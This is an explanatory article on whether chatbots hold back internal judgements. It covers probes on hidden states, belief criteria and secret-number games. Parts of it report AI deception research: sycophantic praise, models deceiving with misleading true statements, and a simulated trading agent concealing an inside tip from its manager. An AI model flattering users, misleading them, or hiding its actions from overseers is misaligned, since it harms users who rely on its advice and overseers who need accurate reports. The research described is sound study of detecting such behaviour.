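# Do language models hold back internal judgements from their users?

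## How a language model reaches an answer, and what it could hold back

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for judgements as well as facts, such as whether a claim is true, an essay is good, or a business will work. The answer often changes with the wording of the question, and many users conclude that the model had an opinion from the start and held it back. If they are right, the model has an internal judgement, which is a state inside it that represents a verdict and helps determine what it does. Its answer then contradicts that verdict or leaves it out.

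Suppose a user who wants to open a café pastes a two-page plan into a chatbot and asks for its opinion. The chatbot replies that the plan is excellent. The user then types "now give me brutal honesty", and the chatbot replies that the café will fail because the rent, which was listed on the first page of the plan, would be 40% of the forecast takings.

The case is invented, but users describe similar ones. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *Great moments when GPT tells you "your idea sucks"* still got unnecessary praise by default and got criticism only after explicitly asking for it, though that criticism was nearly always useful. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measures excess praise by subtracting the praise that a user's message and situation warrant from the praise in the reply, and finds an excess across modern models. In an extreme case, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*,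 users reported that ChatGPT had praised a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". This evidence doesn't show whether the models' internal judgements were less favourable than their praise.

### From a prompt to a reply

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a chatbot produces an answer. The chatbot's software first joins the developer's standing instructions, any earlier turns of the conversation and the new message into one string. It cuts the string into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of several hundred or more numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list at every token and can draw on the lists at earlier tokens, so the numbers at "rent" may reflect the takings forecast from the paragraph before. The list at a given token after a given layer is called a hidden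 state. If the model has an unspoken verdict on the café, it must be somewhere in these hidden states.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply the same multiplication to the hidden state from an earlier layer. *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, from Oliver's Notes, explains the result as the tokens the model would favour if it had to stop at that layer.

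To convert logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Suppose the user had asked for a one-word answer on whether the café will survive, and the logits are 3 for YES and 1 for NO. The difference between them, 2, is the margin. Ignoring all other tokens, the probability of YES is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Logits of 103 and 101 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

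Then the software picks a token. It can always take the most likely one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how often unlikely tokens come up. If YES has a probability of 0.88, roughly one draw in eight gives NO, even though the model and its state are the same. Because a draw can produce a different answer from the one the scores favoured, Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against inferring a model's preference from a single reply.

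The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation until it produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Once it has written "Excellent", the rest of the reply continues from that opening praise. Developers also train many current models to write out a chain of reasoning before the reply, often where the user cannot see it. A model could write "this plan is weak" in that reasoning and then praise the plan in its reply.

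Very little carries over from one turn to the next. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a chatbot might keep something private during a conversation. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are the same for all users and do not change as it runs. The tokens determine everything in the cache that speeds up generation. Many products discard the hidden reasoning after each turn, though newer Claude models keep it by default. In a standard chat, then, only the transcript carries over. When the café owner asks for brutal honesty, the model works from the plan, its earlier praise and the new request.

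### What training rewards

Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then put it through three stages of post-training, which use examples of instructions with good responses, people's preferences between responses, and problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

The preference stage matters most for the café, because nobody can check a forecast of its failure the way they can check a sum. A person, or another model, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The training algorithm then makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. The chosen response only has to seem better than the other, so it can still be wrong. Jurafsky and Martin adapt an example from a public dataset in which a user asks whether ketchup counts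 as a smoothie. The rejected response just says yes, while the preferred one admits ignorance and then falsely claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls preference data a proxy because developers use it in place of an exact description of what people want, which they cannot write down. If the people comparing replies to business plans lean towards the warmer one, training will favour warmth, even for plans that do not deserve it. The resulting fault is usually called sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to what the user seems to believe or want at the expense of accuracy.

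Preference training scores the text of the answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that it does not directly supervise hidden states. It could therefore, in principle, change what a model writes about a plan without changing what the model computes about it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On that view, the café owner is talking to something like a character in a story, and a request for brutal honesty may change how the model plays the part.

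### Looking for a verdict with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They run the model on statements they know to be true or false and save each statement's hidden state at one layer. Then they fit a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. The language model does not change. They then test whether the probe also works on statements they did not use to fit it.

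The usual measure of success is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Take four statements with these scores:

| Statement | Truth | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | true | 0.9 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | 0.6 |
| Madrid is in Italy | false | 0.7 |
| Cairo is in Japan | false | 0.2 |

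There are four ways to pair a true statement with a false one. Oslo scores higher than both Madrid and Cairo, and Lima scores higher than Cairo but lower than Madrid. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold between "true" and "false". With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies three of the four statements correctly. If 0.5 is added to every score, the probe classifies all four as "true" and only two are correct, but the AUC stays at 0.75. A system can therefore rank statements well and still give the same answer to all of them.

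When a probe succeeds, the property is decodable, meaning that the hidden states contain the information, whether or not the model uses it. A probe for the quality of a café plan needs plans of known quality, but the available labels, such as lenders' ratings or a record of which cafés closed, are rough, unlike the labels for capital cities.

### Four explanations of the café case

The café owner probably suspects suppression, meaning that the model concluded the café would fail, could have said so, and wrote praise instead. This would require an internal state that concerns this particular plan and that the model could put into words. Work at Anthropic suggests that states of roughly this type exist. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from neuroscience's distinction between brain activity that people can describe and processing that runs unnoticed. In the full paper, in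 the Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers describe a small, shifting set of unspoken words inside a model that name the concepts it is reasoning with, and that neither simply echo the input nor predict the next token. Suppression would look like "bankruptcy" appearing in that set while the model writes "excellent".

A model can also compute a verdict that never reaches its output. Villuri and colleagues asked a small model (0.6 billion parameters) whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did not, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96. Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* lists several ways such a gap can arise. Later layers may never move the information to where the output is read, or a component may lower a word's score merely because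 the word has already appeared. Instruction tuning can also divert the output from what the earlier computation supports, which comes close to suppression. Researchers can tell these causes apart only by intervening, for instance by switching off a suspected component and checking whether the missing answer appears.

Or perhaps the model had no verdict to lose, because it forms one only when asked. "What do you think?" and "give me brutal honesty" are different inputs, and each may prompt a separate assessment of the plan. Each assessment can be real, and the second may consider the rent when the first focused on the menu. But the wording of the question would bias the verdict.

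The last possibility is that the model never assessed the plan. Its training text contains many encouraging replies to people with plans and many harsh reviews, and it has learned to write both. The criticism would then mention the rent because harsh reviews of business plans complain about costs, and the rent was the cost in the text. In that case, neither the praise nor the criticism is the model's opinion. Accepting the persona account does not require accepting this possibility, since Marks and colleagues think it sensible to attribute beliefs to the Assistant as a character.

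### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Hidden states while the model praises a bad plan | Asking again, with other plans and wordings | The reply to "did you think so all along?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | A negative verdict is decodable, and removing whatever blocks it brings out the criticism | Praise fades when there is nothing to gain by pleasing the user | An admission can match the earlier state; a denial may be more suppression |
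| Loss on the way out | A negative verdict is decodable but barely affects the reply | Good and bad plans alike get praise, whoever is asking; a different answer format may let the verdict through | No better informed than the first reply |
| Verdict on demand | No settled verdict before the question; afterwards, one that varies with the wording | Steady under one wording, different under another | A new verdict, which the model presents as an old one |
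| No assessment | Tone and topic are decodable, the quality of the plan is not | Good plans get the same praise as bad ones, and the same savaging on request | A fluent confession with no earlier verdict behind it |

Researchers can test whether a model forms a verdict only when asked by putting the plan before the question. As Shkolnikov stresses, the tokens processed so far fix the model's state. In models that process text from left to right, later tokens cannot change the hidden states at earlier ones, so the hidden states over the plan are identical whether the user then asks for an opinion or for brutal honesty. If a probe can decode a verdict from those states, the verdict existed before the question. To count against the no-assessment view, though, the probe must separate good plans from bad ones of the same length and polish, because otherwise it may be detecting good prose.

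Asking twice in one chat, as the café owner did, is a poor experiment, because the first reply can influence the second and either could be unrepresentative by chance. A better experiment would use fresh conversations, collect many replies to each wording, and include both strong and weak plans. The most informative test may be to ask for brutal honesty about a strong plan. If the chatbot condemns that too, the café owner has no reason to trust the second answer over the first. Suppression is harder to isolate. Shkolnikov's criterion is that the preference for a misleading answer should change with what there is to gain from misleading the recipient. One could try to test this by presenting the plan as a stranger's. But that also changes the wording, so the verdict might shift even if the chatbot were only producing whatever verdict the wording called for, and the replies alone would not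 show which explanation is right.

Self-reports are the weakest evidence of the three, because the chatbot could reply "honestly, I had doubts from the start" under any of the four explanations. Shkolnikov calls the error of taking such a reply as proof of an earlier verdict "deferred commitment", and illustrates it with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE", then asks for the number. If the game is run many times with all randomness switched off until that final question and switched on for the answer, the model may give different numbers. But every run was in exactly the same state until the answer, so none of them can have contained its own secret choice.

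Kocakir and Ugurdag ran a similar test on a commercial product, ChatGPT Voice. In each of five games, it was asked to think of a five-digit number and score guesses at it. It said each time that it had picked one, and each time its answers contradicted each other by the seventh turn. In one game the first six answers left a single possible number, and ChatGPT rejected it. When the players gave up, ChatGPT named a number in four of the games, each time one that clashed with most of its own scoring, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten. Five games on one account are a small sample. The paper also found, in simulation, that a host with no number who makes every answer fit the earlier ones cannot be told apart from an honest host by the outcomes. The guesser needs 5.92 turns on average against either. Consistent answers about the café would therefore not prove that the model had reached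 a verdict earlier.

A café plan differs from a secret number in that the plan stays in the transcript. If the model computes "weak" from the plan on the first reading, it will compute the same thing on the second without any private memory. A number that the model never wrote down doesn't exist anywhere, because nothing in the transcript determines it. The guessing games are a reason to distrust what a chatbot tells the café owner about its earlier opinion, but they don't show whether it had one.

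## What would count as an internal judgement that is withheld

A model's hidden states can contain all the information needed to judge that a café plan is bad without containing that judgement. They can also contain the judgement without it affecting the reply. Saying that the chatbot withheld its judgement is a stronger claim than either of these and needs stronger evidence.

### Information, use and judgement

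Once the model has processed the plan, its hidden states encode the rent and the forecast takings. A powerful enough probe, trained on plans for cafés that closed and cafés that survived, could learn to predict closures, perhaps very accurately, by comparing the two figures. But the probe would be making that comparison, and the model might never have made it.

Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses this worry using Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists did not describe the board or the rules, yet the model learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes on its hidden states classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. But the hidden states might have held only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and worked out the position itself.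 So Li and colleagues edited the hidden states to represent a different position. The model's predicted moves changed as expected, which showed that it was using the information about the board.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares a probe to someone who forecasts share prices from the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing every tip, but the uncle still believes his own tips and buys shares accordingly. Similarly, a probe can extract correct answers from a model that does not act on them.

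A model may use information without making a judgement about it. For example, it may use the café's rent figure only to repeat it in the reply. A judgement would be an internal state that represents "this café will fail", and we would expect a similar state for a plan that would fail for another reason, such as a street with no passers-by. If editing that state changed the model's advice while the figures for rent and takings stayed the same, the model would be using its judgement as well as the figures.

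### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods of reading a model's beliefs. One trains an ordinary probe on labelled statements. The other trains a probe without labels to give consistent answers to a statement and its negation. Both methods produced probes that met their training targets but apparently did not detect truth. For example, the label-trained probes scored about 80% on plain scientific facts but far lower when the sentences contained "not".

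The paper argues that the trouble goes deeper than these two methods. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is not in doubt, and for such statements "true" largely coincides with "commonly believed" and "easy to check online". Consistency does not separate these properties either. For any statement *x* and any property *P*,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not-*x* or not-*P*) = 1.

Suppose a probe detects whether a statement is "true and commonly believed", and gives a statement a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.7. These sum to 1, so the probe can pass the consistency check as easily as one that detects truth.

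*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform well. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with simple topics, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder ones, such as monetary policy, for later. Disputed claims and forecasts cannot be used to test accuracy because nobody knows the right answers. The café's future is one such case. Researchers can check a candidate state against cafés whose fate they know, but they cannot check its judgement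 about this one, which could be wrong and still count as a judgement.

Coherence means that the state is consistent across related sentences. If it marks "the café will fail" as likely, it should mark "the café will not fail" as unlikely and any paraphrase of the first sentence as likely. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" must add up to 1.

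Uniformity means that the same method of decoding works across subjects. A probe trained on capital cities is evidence about the café only if the model represents truth the same way for both. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researcher's convenience, since a model could track truth in several different ways. They also report some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern representing truth can differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities.

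Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its output, as a person relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and offering it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model picks the umbrella. A researcher then edits the hidden state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model now picks the newspaper, it was relying on that state.

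It is easier to test whether a model uses information about grammar than whether it uses a belief. If a researcher changes the hidden state for "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are" as the next word. The effect of a belief is harder to predict because it depends on the system's goal, and a true belief is as useful for deceiving as for informing. For example, a model could rely on the verdict "this café will fail" when advising a bank, but give the owner the same praise whether or not it had reached that verdict. An experiment that looked only at the reply to the owner would miss the verdict.

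A state can meet one condition and fail another. The uncle's reversed tips meet the accuracy condition but fail the use condition. A state that tracks whether a statement is both true and commonly believed can meet the coherence condition, but it will fail accuracy on true statements that few people believe. A model could also meet all four conditions on statements about geography and arithmetic without ever having marked the claim that this café will fail in the same way, because that sentence does not appear in the plan.

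### Whether a text predictor needs beliefs

Some critics think the search is misconceived. Bender and colleagues (2021) called a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that joins pieces of text according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022) allowed that a model contains knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does. We would take the remark that "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" as a figure of speech. On this view, the criticism of the café is a likely continuation of the request for criticism, and it is a mistake to ask whether the model believed it earlier.

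Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the critics confuse a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about which companies will do well. A system that only predicts text could likewise benefit from tracking what is true. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose next words are easier to predict with some grasp of physics.

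This reply shows only that models could have beliefs, as Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge. They treat whether models do have beliefs as a largely empirical question, because some environments put little pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs, or even put pressure against forming any. They also leave open whether a language model's internal states amount to a model of the world. Othello-GPT is weak evidence that they do, but Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, which makes the game a poor stand-in for the physical world.

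The reply is also weaker for judgements about a café's prospects than for facts about capital cities. Most texts that name the capital of France name the right city, so a model that tracks the fact predicts them better. When someone posts a business plan and strangers respond, the tone of the forum probably predicts the responses better than whether the business succeeds. A model could therefore have something like beliefs about geography but not about the business plan it is shown.

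### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. This approach suits representationalists, such as the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, who hold that a belief is an internal state with the right content and role. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them best explains its behaviour, whatever goes on inside. An interpretationist would ask what else the model does with the café plan. It might advise a bank against the loan, rank the plan below a rival and refuse to bet on the café's survival. If everything it does except its reply to the owner fits the belief that the café will fail, that belief is part of the best explanation of its behaviour, and its praise for the plan needs a different explanation.

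Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 separate questions, which called for one numerical probability, two graded judgements and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For the decisions, the assumption was

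log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β above zero.

A stronger belief must therefore make "yes" more likely, but α and β can differ between questions. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order. Weaker models did much worse, and wording affected their decisions more. A model should make the same decisions whether it is told to act when the probability exceeds one third, told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the question was a bet, while the strongest model tested, GPT-5.6 Terra, decided almost the same way in all three versions.

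In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This counts against the idea that capable models routinely say one thing and act on another. But none of these tasks involved a user hoping to hear that their work was good.

Smolin and Wilder also let two models reason in writing before giving a probability. They sampled several passages of reasoning for each case and several answers after each passage. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which passage the answer followed, so the beliefs formed partly during the reasoning. They add that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

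Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, since a slight change of wording can produce a very different answer. They suggest two defences: each conversation might count as a separate agent with its own beliefs, or a model might pursue a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, by saying things it does not believe. The café owner's suspicion is a version of the second defence. On that reading, the change from praise to criticism is a sign of lying, whereas the critics take it as a sign that the model has no belief at all.

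Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why behaviour alone may not settle whether a model is withholding a judgement. We usually infer beliefs from actions by assuming we know what someone wants. A dog that runs to the kitchen probably believes there is food there, because dogs want food. With a chatbot, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. Praise for a café plan is equally consistent with a model that thinks the plan is good and aims to be accurate, and with one that thinks the plan is bad and aims to please.

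### When the question creates the verdict

Deferred commitment is a further difficulty, as the secret-number games showed. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies models with a game of twenty questions. In the prompt, the model gets a list of words and their attributes, with instructions to choose one word in secret and answer only "yes" or "no".

Suppose the list is dog, trout, hammer and violin. The model says it is ready, but nothing in the conversation favours any of the four. The player asks whether the thing is alive, and the model says yes, which leaves dog and trout. The player asks whether it is a pet, and the model says yes again. If the player then asks for the secret word, the model will probably say "dog", as though that had been the word from the beginning. If it had said no to the first question, the word would have been "hammer" or "violin".

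Kocakir and Ugurdag measured how fast this narrowing happens in simulations of their number-guessing game. The median number of possible secrets that still fitted the answers was 3,864 after one scored guess, 5 after four and 1 after five. By then the answers determined the secret, even if the host had never chosen one.

Shkolnikov compared games with and without a real secret, using the open models Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt only told a model to choose one of ten options secretly, its later answers were spread across the ten. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, the model gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. Shkolnikov also sampled an answer from the model's own probabilities and added it to the conversation. The model then kept to that answer in about 99% of continuations, and its explanations justified whichever option was sampled.

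Luo and colleagues asked models for their secret at several points in a game and interpreted changes in the answers as shifts in belief. Shkolnikov found similar changes when the models had no secret, and therefore no earlier belief to change. When the conversation contained a secret, the models could keep it, and their answers hardly changed.

The model can recover the rent from the café conversation, as it can the stated secret, but the conversation doesn't contain a verdict. The owner's request for brutal honesty implies that there are faults to find, so it may produce the verdict rather than reveal it. Researchers can make the same mistake with probes. If a researcher adds the sentence "This café will fail" to the plan and probes the hidden state at the last word of that sentence, the result reflects the model's response to a sentence the owner never wrote.

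An interpretationist could object that the order of events matters less than this suggests. People believe many things they have never thought about, such as that their dentist was born after 1800. If a model would call the plan weak under almost any neutral wording, perhaps it believed so before anyone asked. Philosophers call such beliefs dispositional, and call beliefs that are active at the moment occurrent. Goldstein and Levinstein place dispositional beliefs in a model's weights and occurrent ones in the activity that a prompt sets off. The café owner's complaint holds only if the verdict was occurrent, meaning active while the model wrote its praise, because a dispositional verdict means only that a different question would have produced a different answer.

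### From a judgement to a withheld judgement

A judgement is withheld only if it existed before the request for brutal honesty that later brought it out, the model could have stated it, and something else overrode it. A verdict the model reached in hidden reasoning just before its first reply would count, even though the owner had already asked what the model thought.

A model may be unable to state a verdict that researchers can decode from its hidden states. The small model that answered YES to every logic problem, for example, may have been unable to express what the probe could read. The natural test is to ask in another way and see whether the model states the verdict, but Smith and colleagues warn that a new prompt can change what a model believes instead of revealing it. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise.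 When they gave it openly fictional roles, the line "You can stop roleplaying now" was almost always enough to make it identify itself as Gemini again. Asking a model for brutal honesty might likewise either change its verdict or reveal one it already had. To show that the request revealed an existing verdict, researchers would need to find that verdict in the hidden states behind the praise as well as in the criticism.

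Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 models with hidden beliefs, verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and showed that these beliefs carried over to new tasks. Few experiments establish what a model believes this carefully. Lie detectors based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been told to lie. A detector that read the reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that show up in reasoning.

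A withheld judgement still has to meet the condition of use, because a verdict is overridden only if it pushes the reply towards criticism and is outweighed. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model chooses between PRAISE and CRITICISE, and that different parts of it add to the margin in favour of PRAISE. If the verdict adds −2 and a tendency to please adds 5, the margin is 3 and the probability of PRAISE is about 0.95. If researchers remove the tendency to please, the margin becomes −2 and the probability falls to about 0.12. If the verdict is instead decodable but adds nothing, it is not overridden, because it had no effect on the reply to begin with. The margin is then 5, and removing the tendency to please brings it to 0, which makes the two answers equally likely.

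Random sampling can also make a reply look like withholding. Shkolnikov asked models about an equipment log they had been given and measured the probability of each answer before the software picked one. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer, about one in five replies was false, including some where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. In those cases the false reply came from the random draw, and nothing inside the model had suppressed the true answer.

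A model can withhold a judgement without saying anything false. The chatbot could tell the owner that the menu is original and the street is lively, both of which may be true, and not mention the rent. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that were not false. Checking for false sentences would not catch such an answer.

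### Intent

A model can meet all of these conditions without intending to mislead anyone, because training may have made a warm tone outweigh a negative verdict. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives by its shape. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner will conclude. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Researchers can distinguish the last two cases by changing what the other party believes and checking whether the behaviour changes too. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit.

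Shkolnikov ran a test of this type with a simulated trading agent that had acted on an inside tip and then had to report to its manager. The models' preference for hiding the tip responded to whether concealment could work. It was higher when the manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. With negatively worded questions, the difference was only 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen.

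That still does not show that the models had a deceptive aim of their own. Telling the agent to maximise returns made concealment more likely even when concealment would have lost money, so the models were not simply pursuing the goal in the prompt. Telling them to hide the source raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a goal and a reason to hide it. Any strategy the prompt did not supply could have come from the training text.

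Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy from the strategic deception they want to detect. They argue that developers can probably measure sycophancy and train against it without determining whether the model meant to deceive, because it shows up in behaviour.

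## How probes read truth from hidden states, and what else they may read

If the chatbot judged the café plan weak while it wrote its praise, a probe might find that judgement in its hidden states. Researchers have trained such probes since 2022, mostly on plain facts such as which country a city is in, and many of the probes classify new statements well. But true statements are also often familiar, plausible, and what a helpful assistant would say, and a probe can score well by detecting any of these properties instead of truth.

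### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, researchers save one hidden state for each labelled statement. They usually take it from the last word or the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole claim. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, but in this invented example it has two:

| Statement | Truth | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Rome is in Italy | true | (2, 1) |
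| Accra is in Ghana | true | (0, −1) |
| Paris is in Japan | false | (0, 1) |
| Nairobi is in Peru | false | (−2, −1) |

A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state *h* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose training sets the weights *w* to (2, −2) and *b* to 0. The total for Rome is 2 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. Accra also gets 2, and the two false statements get −2, which gives a probability of 0.12. This method is called logistic regression.

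Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a method that needs no fitting. They subtract the average hidden state of the false statements from the average hidden state of the true ones. In our example, the false average is (−1, 0) and the true average is (1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). Using the difference as the weights gives Rome a score of 4, Accra and Paris 0, and Nairobi −4. This is a worse classifier, since Accra and Paris get the same score, but it describes the example more accurately, because going from a false statement to a true one about the same continent adds exactly (2, 0) to the hidden state. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from that direction to cancel the effect of the continent. When the test statements are of the same kind as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark apply a similar tilt by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the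 covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together.

The test statements should preferably be about a new topic, because a probe trained only on sentences about cities might have learned some quirk of those sentences.

### The early results

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected models to track truth because doing so helps them predict text. For example, a passage that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to explain that people once believed this.

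They assembled 6,084 statements on six topics. For most topics, they took facts from a table and made false statements by swapping in a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. Their probe was a small neural network rather than a linear formula. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, with Llama's results ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. When they instead showed OPT a few labelled examples and asked it to classify the statements itself, it got about 54% right.

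The probe did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had written. Its accuracy was at most 64%, although its AUC reached 0.76. It ranked the sentences better than it classified them because it labelled about 70% of them true when only about half were. Raising the threshold increased accuracy to 71%. In all of these tests, the model was either processing sentences that people had prepared or making its own mistakes, so it was not lying, despite the paper's title.

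Levinstein and Herrmann showed that the probe also failed on sentences containing "not". Marks and Tegmark responded to that criticism using simpler statements and three sizes of Llama 2. To find which hidden states affected the model's answer, they first gave it the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked it to label the statement TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the states over the last word and the full stop moved the answer towards TRUE, so they trained their probes on those states.

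Adding negated sentences to the training data helped the probes generalize, and so did using a larger model. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A quirk of sentences about numbers is unlikely to explain that result.

### Searching for truth without labels

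Labels limit a probe to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It saves the hidden state of each and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, which we can call p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

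[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises inconsistency, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises indecision. Without it, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything and be perfectly consistent. For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give no loss at all.

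The resulting probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. In one experiment, close to what the café owner suspects, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to induce the models to answer wrongly too. This had little effect on most of the models. The accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe on its hidden states was still 83.8% accurate.

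The method rests on the assumption that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Levinstein and Herrmann had already given a counterexample, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can pass the test. For example, let *h* be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a probe sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the other term is 0 as well. The probe therefore has a perfect loss, even though it only tracks whether the number of letters is even.

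The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested which probes training does find, using film reviews and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They randomly added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, they stated in the prompt whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

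In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic but did not state her opinion. She always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, though two simpler unsupervised methods mostly did not. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have a similar problem, because a model that predicts human writing benefits from representing what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs are about as consistent as the truth. They add that their results can be interpreted in more than one way, and that the probe in the second experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

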